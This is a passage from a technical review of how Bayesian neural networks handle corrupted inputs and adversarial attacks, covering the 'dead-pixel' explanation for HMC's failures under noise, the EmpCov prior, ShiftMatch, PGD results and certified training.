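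The argument differs slightly for convolutional networks because a filter uses the same weights at every position in the image. A pixel that is always black causes no problem by itself, since the weights that multiply it also multiply other pixels. But a convolution is equivalent to applying a fully connected layer to each small patch separately. If all the training patches satisfy a linear equation, the corresponding combination of filter weights has the same distribution in the posterior as in the prior.

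This helps to explain which corruptions do the most damage. Moving a digit sideways doesn't create new kinds of patches, and a convolutional BNN is very robust to it. Gaussian noise adds variation in every direction, including directions in which the training patches never varied.

To test the theory directly, Izmailov and colleagues calculated the principal components of the MNIST images, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Along the low-variance components, the HMC weights followed their prior distribution almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. They added noise to test images along either the 50 highest-variance or the 50 lowest-variance components. The two methods were about equally robust to noise along the high-variance components, but only MAP was robust to noise along the low-variance ones. This is strong evidence for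 the mechanism, because the experiment varies only the direction of the noise.

The theory also predicts that BNNs will perform poorly with very small training sets, even without a shift. Fifty images can span at most 50 of MNIST's 784 input dimensions, which leaves at least 734 undetermined. With 50 training images, the BNN reached 53.4% accuracy and MAP reached 66.4%. With 1,000 images, the two were almost equal, at 90.3% and 90.2%.

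### Why less faithful methods do better

A deep ensemble averages several approximate MAP estimates. Each has small weights in the undetermined directions, so their average is also robust to changes in those directions. Dropout also starts from an approximate MAP estimate, and randomly removing units doesn't create large weights. SWAG fits its Gaussian to weights from late in training, when weight decay has already shrunk the undetermined ones.

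Weight decay isn't always necessary for robustness to corruption, because weights that the training data don't determine keep their initial values, which are usually small. MAP-style training without weight decay was still competitive under corruption. When Izmailov and colleagues trained without weight decay from larger random initial weights, robustness to most corruptions fell.

Mean-field VI usually avoids the problem because its approximation is too simple to represent the posterior. Take the two pixels that always have equal values. The data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, so the posterior is a long, thin ridge. VI with an independent Gaussian for each weight can't represent a diagonal ridge and fits a small blob inside it. In a linear model with 60,000 examples, pixel values of size 1 and noise variance 1, each weight's fitted standard deviation is

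$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100+60{,}000}} \approx 0.004.$$

The difference therefore varies about 25 times less than under the exact posterior. A Gaussian that allows correlations could represent the ridge and would have the same problem as HMC. Mean-field VI also has this problem with pixels that are always black, because the weight on each of those pixels is individually undetermined.

Izmailov and colleagues compared the methods on corrupted MNIST digits, using a fully connected network. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

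| Test images | MAP | Mean-field VI | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Scaling | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |

VI does much better than HMC under noise and brightness changes, as the theory predicts. Under motion blur and scaling, VI and HMC do about equally well and both do worse than MAP, so undetermined weights probably don't explain every case of poor performance.

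The early good results for approximate BNNs are therefore weak evidence about exact Bayesian averaging. MultiSWAG, which averages several SWAG approximations from separate training runs, is more accurate than MAP under shift and arguably closer to the full posterior, so robustness may not always fall as a method becomes more Bayesian.

Models that are linear in their weights also largely avoid the problem. In Bayesian linear regression, the average prediction equals the MAP prediction. If the prior has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and a test input moves by $v$ in a direction that was constant in training, the prediction changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance $v^\top\Sigma_0 v$. The average prediction therefore stays the same while the uncertainty rises, as one would want from a Bayesian model. Gaussian process regression behaves the same way.

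### Changing the prior

Standard alternatives to the Gaussian prior, such as Laplace and Student-t priors, don't solve the problem. Neither does a "cold" posterior, which raises the posterior density to a power $1/T$ with $T$ below 1. Setting $T = 0.01$ reduces the standard deviation in an undetermined direction by a factor of ten. At this temperature, accuracy improved under some kinds of noise but fell under brightness and stripe corruptions, and the average over all corruptions hardly changed.

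Izmailov and colleagues instead designed a prior around the training inputs. If the $n$ inputs $x_i$ have a mean of zero, their empirical covariance is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i x_i^\top,$$

and the "EmpCov" prior for the first-layer weights is

$$p(w^1) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant, not an attack budget. Along a principal component with data variance $\sigma_i^2$, the prior variance is $\alpha\sigma_i^2+\epsilon$. If the data don't vary in some direction, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the posterior keeps the weights close to zero in that direction. For a convolutional layer, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of image patches. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

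The EmpCov prior improved the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 under most shifts, and made both competitive with deep ensembles. With a convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. But it barely helped with brightness or fog, and slightly reduced accuracy with stripes. On low-contrast CIFAR-10 images, the BNN was still less accurate than MAP.

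Brightness and fog are different because they raise the average pixel value. If every pixel increases by $c$, a convolutional filter's output changes by $c$ times the sum of its weights. The brightness corruption raises the average by 1.44 standard deviations, so if a filter's weights sum to −0.5, its output falls by 0.72 across the whole image, which may be enough for a ReLU to set it to zero. A second prior that favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero greatly improved accuracy under brightness and fog. With this prior, the convolutional BNN matched or beat MAP on all but two of the MNIST corruptions.

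EmpCov assumes that directions with little variance contain little useful information. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, point out that Zellner's g-prior, an older statistical prior, instead allows larger weights in those directions. That can be better if a useful input has a small scale. EmpCov can also favour the wrong features. In a version of MNIST with ten extra pixels that reveal the label during training but not testing, EmpCov lowered the fully connected BNN's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. These pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed them large weights.

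### Correcting the inputs

EmpCov requires a new HMC run and applies only to the first layer. Similar problems can occur deeper in the network, for example when a hidden unit's output is zero for every training image. Wang and Aitchison's method, ShiftMatch, leaves the posterior unchanged and adjusts the activations at each layer during testing. It makes the mean and covariance of a batch of test activations match those of the training data. In one dimension, if the training activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and the corrupted ones have 2 and 3, it subtracts 2 and divides by 3. The general form is

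$$\tilde H_{\text{test}}\,\hat\Sigma_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\,\hat\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{1/2} + M_{\text{train}},$$

where $\tilde H_{\text{test}}$ contains the test activations minus their mean, $\hat\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ and $\hat\Sigma_{\text{train}}$ are the two covariances, and $M_{\text{train}}$ is the training mean. For images, the method matches covariances between positions, which allows it to reverse simple effects such as Gaussian blur.

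Applying ShiftMatch to the training data changes nothing, so Wang and Aitchison could reuse the HMC samples from the 2021 study. At the highest level of CIFAR-10 corruption, ShiftMatch raised the BNN's accuracy by 24.6 points and an ensemble's by 12.4. The same sampled weights were far more robust when the activations were closer to those in training, which is further evidence that the failure came from how these weights respond to unfamiliar inputs, not from bad sampling alone.

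With ShiftMatch, the BNN beat an ordinary deep ensemble, but the comparison favours the BNN because ShiftMatch uses a batch of corrupted test images, which would help ensembles too. The method is also useful only where such a batch is available, as with a camera in steady fog, and not where a system receives one unusual image at a time.

*Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022) puts the randomness in the network's units instead of its weights. Corrupting an input changes the outputs of every layer, and random variation in the units can make later layers more robust to such changes. According to the paper, this should work for mild corruptions, whose effects resemble the random variation, and less well for severe ones.

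*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) returns to the prior and makes it depend on both the training inputs and the new input $x^*$:

$$p(\theta\mid x_{1:n}, x^*).$$

In its motivating example, which is similar to the black pixel, one of two inputs is fixed during training but can vary afterwards. EmpCov makes the network less sensitive to such an input, whereas this method, called VIDS, aims to make predictions more uncertain when the input moves away from the training data. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration than existing methods on real and synthetic data. Because the prior depends on $x^*$, each test input has its own posterior.

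### Larger models and real shifts

Recent tests on larger models use approximate methods, which mostly give modest gains. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) describes a Bayesian way to fine-tune large language models by adding small trainable matrices. After fine-tuning on one set of multiple-choice questions, the method was the most accurate on five of six shifted sets, but its largest lead over the next-best method was 1.5 points, on health questions. A Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around an already trained solution, was better calibrated under small shifts, while Bayesian-LoRA was the best calibrated in three of the four subjects with large shifts.

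Results on image benchmarks are similarly mixed. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) tests a method that approximates the posterior after ordinary training. The method's log-likelihood was competitive on MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees and on some but not all CIFAR-10 corruptions. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) builds uncertainty into a network's attention layers and reports that the resulting model's accuracy lead on clean CIFAR-10 images persists under corruption.

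Artificial corruptions may not represent the shifts that occur in practice, where several things often change at once. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested nine approximate methods on the real task of deciding from electrical recordings whether a rodent was awake, in REM sleep or in non-REM sleep. They trained two kinds of network on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice and tested them under shift on narcoleptic mice, mice from other laboratories, and rats.

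Model averaging generally improved accuracy and calibration on the shifted recordings, but gave only modest gains on new recordings from the original source. The best methods were deep ensembles and two related methods that average the results of several training runs, one of which was MultiSWAG. They beat methods that explore the region around a single solution, such as SWAG and mean-field VI. Sørensen and colleagues describe *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) as having reached a similar result on other realistic shifts, with gains that varied by task and network.

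The sleep study did not include full-dataset HMC, so it doesn't contradict the 2021 findings. Most of the nine methods started from a MAP estimate or averaged several such estimates, so they should have small weights in directions the training data don't determine. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each training step, would eventually spread those weights to match their prior, but a short run from the MAP estimate may not do so.

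The shifted datasets were also small, with only four to eight recordings in each of four of the five. They could differ from the training data in equipment and scoring rules as well as in the animals. A change in scoring rules alters the relation between input and label, so these tests go beyond covariate shift in the strict sense. Averaging often helped to identify shifted recordings, faulty signals and predictions that an expert should check, but not the cases on which two human scorers disagreed. Such disagreement may reflect aleatoric uncertainty.

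## Does robustness to one kind of change bring robustness to the other?

A classifier that withstands small attacks must also withstand some random noise, but one that withstands noise may still fail under attack, and neither kind of robustness extends reliably to other kinds of shift. There is little direct evidence for BNNs, because the main studies tested either attacks or natural shift. Two theoretical results allow a closer comparison, because both concern directions in which the training data do not vary. The vanishing-gradient theorem suggests that BNNs should resist attacks, while the dead-pixel result explains why they fail under noise.

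### One random weight

As the dead-pixel result shows, a weight on an input that is always zero in training keeps its prior. This prior is usually symmetric around zero, so the effects of positive and negative weights can cancel when averaged across sampled networks. But each sampled network still has a random weight on that input, which affects its output once the input is no longer zero.

A single ReLU unit can show both effects. Suppose the unit has a bias of 1 and receives an input $x$, which was zero throughout training, through a weight $w$ with a standard normal prior. Its output is $\max(0, 1+wx)$. The MAP estimate sets $w$ to zero, so its output is 1 for every $x$. The average output over the posterior, for positive $x$, is

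$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\max(0,\,1+wx)\big] = \Phi(1/x) + x\,\varphi(1/x),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. The slope of this average is $\varphi(1/x)$.

| Input $x$ | MAP output | Average output | Slope of the average | Networks with the unit at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.00003 | 0.002 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.242 | 16% |
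| 3 | 1 | 1.763 | 0.377 | 37% |

At $x = 0.3$, the unit is on in nearly every sampled network. The output is linear in $w$ there, so the increases in some networks cancel the decreases in others. At $x = 3$, the unit outputs zero in 37% of the networks. The output can't fall further in those networks but can keep rising in the others, so the average goes up.

All derivatives of the average are zero at $x = 0$, so an attacker who computed them there would learn nothing about the rise further out. A unit close to its threshold is less protected. With a bias of 0 instead of 1, the average output is about $0.4|x|$, which rises as soon as $x$ moves away from 0. In a network whose units have a smooth spread of scores, the average would have zero slope at $x = 0$ and then rise roughly with the square of $x$.

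With many undetermined inputs, $x$ is the prior's standard deviation times the Euclidean length of the change. For example, if 100 pixels were always black and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the standard MNIST attack, which moves each pixel by 0.3, gives $x = 0.1 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.3$. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 gives $x \approx 3$. If both changes are measured on the same brightness scale, the attack falls in the flat part of the curve and the noise in the steep part.

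Only the average over the whole posterior has this protection. An attacker targeting one sampled network can choose the direction of each pixel's change based on the sign of its weight. That changes the unit's score by about $0.3 \times 100 \times 0.08 = 2.4$, more than enough to switch it off.

### Do both results hold for the same network?

The orthogonal-gradient and dead-pixel results can apply to the same networks, although the two papers' assumptions look quite different. Bortolussi and colleagues prove that the orthogonal gradient vanishes for infinitely wide networks, and they need a very accurate fit for the loss gradient along the data to vanish too. Izmailov and colleagues study finite networks that are not linear in their weights. The results overlap because, for flat data and a fully connected network, the mirror-image symmetry described earlier makes the average orthogonal gradient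 zero at any width, and the dead-pixel result also applies to these networks.

Infinitely wide networks can also be sensitive to large shifts. Consider one with a single hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, trained on one noiseless example with input $(1, 0)$ and target 1. Its kernel has a known formula, from which the average prediction at $(1, t)$ for positive $t$ is

$$m(1,t) = 1 + \frac{t-\arctan t}{\pi}.$$

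This has zero slope at $t = 0$ and equals 1.003 at $t = 0.3$, 1.07 at $t = 1$ and 1.56 at $t = 3$, much like the single unit. Bortolussi and colleagues plot the same pattern for their data on a line. The orthogonal derivative of the infinite-width limit is zero everywhere on the line but not away from it, where its size depends heavily on the assumed noise in the targets.

Izmailov and colleagues point out that the average and MAP predictions coincide in Gaussian process regression. They also coincide in this example, but the shared prediction still changes with $t$. The MAP estimate that stays constant is for a finite network, where the Gaussian prior sets all the undetermined first-layer weights to zero.

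The theorem also requires the flat subspace to pass through the origin, which matters if an input is constant but not zero. Suppose a pixel always equals 1 and feeds a linear unit. The data then determine only the sum of the pixel's weight and the bias. If that sum has to be 1 and the two priors are equal, the posterior average and the MAP estimate both give the pixel a weight of 0.5. An attacker can then follow a nonzero gradient in a direction the data never varied. Subtracting the average training image from every input removes this problem.

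The two results are compatible for centred, flat data, but together they give little reason to prefer a BNN. The MAP prediction doesn't change when the input moves in the undetermined directions. The exact average can match the MAP prediction when the input changes very little, but moves away from it when the change is large.

### Why does PGD still work?

Neither result predicts how badly BNNs do under PGD. The table gives, in per cent, accuracy on noisy MNIST digits (Izmailov and colleagues) and PGD results at budgets of 0.1 (Bortolussi and colleagues) and 0.3 (Feng and colleagues). The networks differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

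| Method | Noise, standard deviation 3 | PGD, 0.1 | PGD, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 43.2 | 86.4 | 0.57 |
| Mean-field VI | 62.5 | 50.8 | 0.64 |
| One ordinary network | 70.6 | 33.4 | 1.10 |

The methods rank in opposite orders in the first two columns. This suggests that better posterior sampling protects against small attacks but does harm under heavy noise, though the evidence of protection may be unreliable because the second column comes from the weaker attack on the average loss. All three methods fail under the stronger attack and larger budget in the third column.

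The dead-pixel result doesn't explain the third column. Undetermined weights should hurt HMC much more than an ordinary network, as they do under heavy noise, but in that column the two are within a percentage point of each other. Noise as large as the attack budget also barely hurt the HMC network of Feng and colleagues, so their attacks must exploit a weakness that random changes of this size rarely trigger.

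The most likely explanation is that PGD follows gradients along the data. A classifier has to respond to the differences between a 4 and a 9, so averaging can't remove these gradients without leaving the classifier unable to tell such digits apart. In the line experiment of Bortolussi and colleagues, moving the input by 0.1 would change the output of the widest HMC network (with $\sigma = 0.4$) by about 0.12 if the move is along the line, but by only 0.0013 if it is away from the line.

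Melamed and colleagues found more evidence for this in ordinary networks. They projected MNIST onto 32 directions, trained three-layer networks starting from progressively smaller first-layer weights, and measured how large a change PGD needed to flip the predicted labels of 200 images. Smaller initial weights made the networks more robust to unrestricted attacks and to attacks orthogonal to the data, but had almost no effect on robustness to attacks within the 32 directions. Controlling the orthogonal weights can improve robustness to unrestricted attacks only up to a point, because an unrestricted attacker can always choose changes within the data subspace.

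The finite number of sampled networks probably contributes too, because Bekasov and Murray's attacks became much weaker when new posterior samples replaced the ones under attack. But Feng and colleagues' ten-network attacks succeeded against VI and dropout, which suggests that the networks in those methods share much of their gradient, as they would if they all responded to the same features of the data.

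Less evidence supports Bortolussi and colleagues' view that an imperfect fit explains their weaker results on FashionMNIST. Feng and colleagues' HMC network was over 99% accurate on unaltered MNIST digits but still failed under PGD, so high accuracy alone is not enough for robustness. An imperfect fit remains a possible explanation, because high test accuracy doesn't prove that the loss is zero everywhere on the manifold.

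The curvature of real data manifolds could also leave orthogonal gradients that don't cancel, though the evidence is indirect. Melamed and colleagues calculate that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions account for 95% of its variance. The images are therefore close to a flat subspace, but the other 2,856 directions account for the remaining 5%, so the theorem doesn't apply exactly to these images. Bortolussi and colleagues measured orthogonal gradients directly only on artificial data, for which they knew the manifold.

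Attacking a BNN with the EmpCov prior would help to separate these explanations. Izmailov and colleagues tested this prior, which keeps first-layer weights small in directions where the data hardly vary, on natural shifts but not on attacks. Because the prior is symmetric, it would keep the average orthogonal gradient at zero for flat, centred data, and it would also shrink the individual networks' gradients. If the prior's standard deviation in those directions were ten times smaller, the gradient left over from finite sampling would be roughly ten times smaller too.

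A large gain under PGD would then suggest that leftover gradients orthogonal to the data had caused much of the damage. A small gain would point to gradients along the data, where EmpCov allows the largest weights. The experiments with smaller initial weights suggest some improvement but not full robustness.

### Certified training and unfamiliar images

Evidence in the other direction comes from Wicker and colleagues, who trained BNNs to resist attacks using their robust likelihood and then tested how uncertain these BNNs were about images from unfamiliar classes.

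For networks trained on MNIST digits, the unfamiliar images were clothes from FashionMNIST. With all five methods of approximate inference, certified training made the networks more uncertain about clothes while they stayed confident about digits. Wicker and colleagues also divided the networks' average confidence on clothes by their average confidence on digits, and certified training consistently lowered this ratio.

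The CIFAR-10 networks were tested on unfamiliar images of house numbers from SVHN. After standard training, the BNNs were more confident about the house numbers than about the CIFAR-10 test photographs, the opposite of what a user would want. Certified training reversed this for two of the three inference methods, but not for SWAG. It also made the networks less confident about the CIFAR-10 photographs. Wicker and colleagues consider this reasonable because accuracy was only about 60%, but a general loss of confidence may explain some of the drop on house numbers.

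A more serious limitation is that their measure of uncertainty averages the entropies of the separate networks, which gives only the aleatoric term and leaves out disagreement between networks. The results therefore show only that individual networks became less confident. An ordinary network trained on the same bounds might change in the same way, but the comparison included only BNNs.

These are also tests of semantic shift, not covariate shift. Wicker and colleagues didn't use a corruption benchmark, so their results don't show whether certified BNNs stay accurate on corrupted images.

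A certificate covers any natural change that stays within the budget. At a budget of 0.1, it covers a uniform brightening of up to 0.1. It is much less useful against random noise, because it doesn't apply if even one pixel changes by more than the budget. If each of MNIST's 784 pixels receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance that they all stay within 0.1 is about 1 in $10^{16}$, ignoring the limits on brightness. With a standard deviation of 0.025, it is about 95%. The network may still classify the noisier image correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

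### Noise, fog and ordinary networks

For Gaussian noise, there is an exact link between the two kinds of robustness. In 2019, Nic Ford, Justin Gilmer and colleagues applied a known geometric inequality to image classifiers. Add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of an image, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If $\mu$ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error satisfies

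$$d_{\text{median}} \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image wrong at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of those copies are within a Euclidean distance of 0.23 of an error. The noise has a typical length of $0.1\times\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$, which is 24 times larger. Occasional errors under random noise therefore guarantee that much smaller, well-chosen changes can also cause errors.

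Rearranging the inequality shows that resistance to attacks brings resistance to noise. If the median distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error is at least $r$, the error rate under noise is at most $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$. For $r = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this is 0.13%. The inequality doesn't show that resistance to noise brings resistance to attacks. With the same $\sigma$, even an error rate of one in $10^{23}$ would leave at least half of the noisy copies within a distance of 1 of an error, and the nearest error could be much closer than that.

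The inequality depends only on which inputs the classifier gets wrong, so it applies to a BNN's averaged prediction as well as to a single network. Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors of trained classifiers were about as far away as the formula predicts for a flat boundary between classes. Training on noisy images gave some protection against small attacks, and adversarial training improved accuracy under noise. Defences that only hid their gradients from attackers did not improve accuracy under noise, so testing with noise is a useful check on claims of robustness. The random changes that Carbone and colleagues applied to BNNs were a similar check.

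The effect of adversarial training on robustness to corruption depends on the type of corruption. In 2019, Dong Yin and colleagues separated images into high frequencies (rapid changes from pixel to pixel) and low frequencies (gradual changes across the picture). Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both made networks rely less on high frequencies. This improved their accuracy under noise and blur, which mainly affect high frequencies, but reduced it under fog and changes in contrast, which mainly affect low ones. Average accuracy over all corruptions can hide this trade-off.

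Convolutional BNNs show a similar split on MNIST. The EmpCov prior helped with noise, while the prior on filter sums helped with fog and brightness but not with Gaussian noise. Robustness to one natural corruption may not even carry over to another, so it is weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compare many certified training methods for ordinary networks under the same conditions and conclude that certified training has the potential to improve generalisation to shifted data. However, it lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which limits where it could help. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a network trained with IBP was 48.5% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 91.3% after standard training. If corruption doesn't make the IBP network more accurate, it can outperform the standard network only when the standard network's accuracy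 falls below 48.5%. The gap was much smaller on MNIST with a budget of 0.1, where accuracy was 98.9% with IBP and 99.5% with standard training.

Mao and colleagues also find that certified networks make many of the same mistakes. Averaging corrects errors only when networks make different ones, so a BNN made of certified networks might gain less from averaging than an ordinary ensemble. This is only an inference, because the study compared networks trained with different methods, not samples from one posterior.
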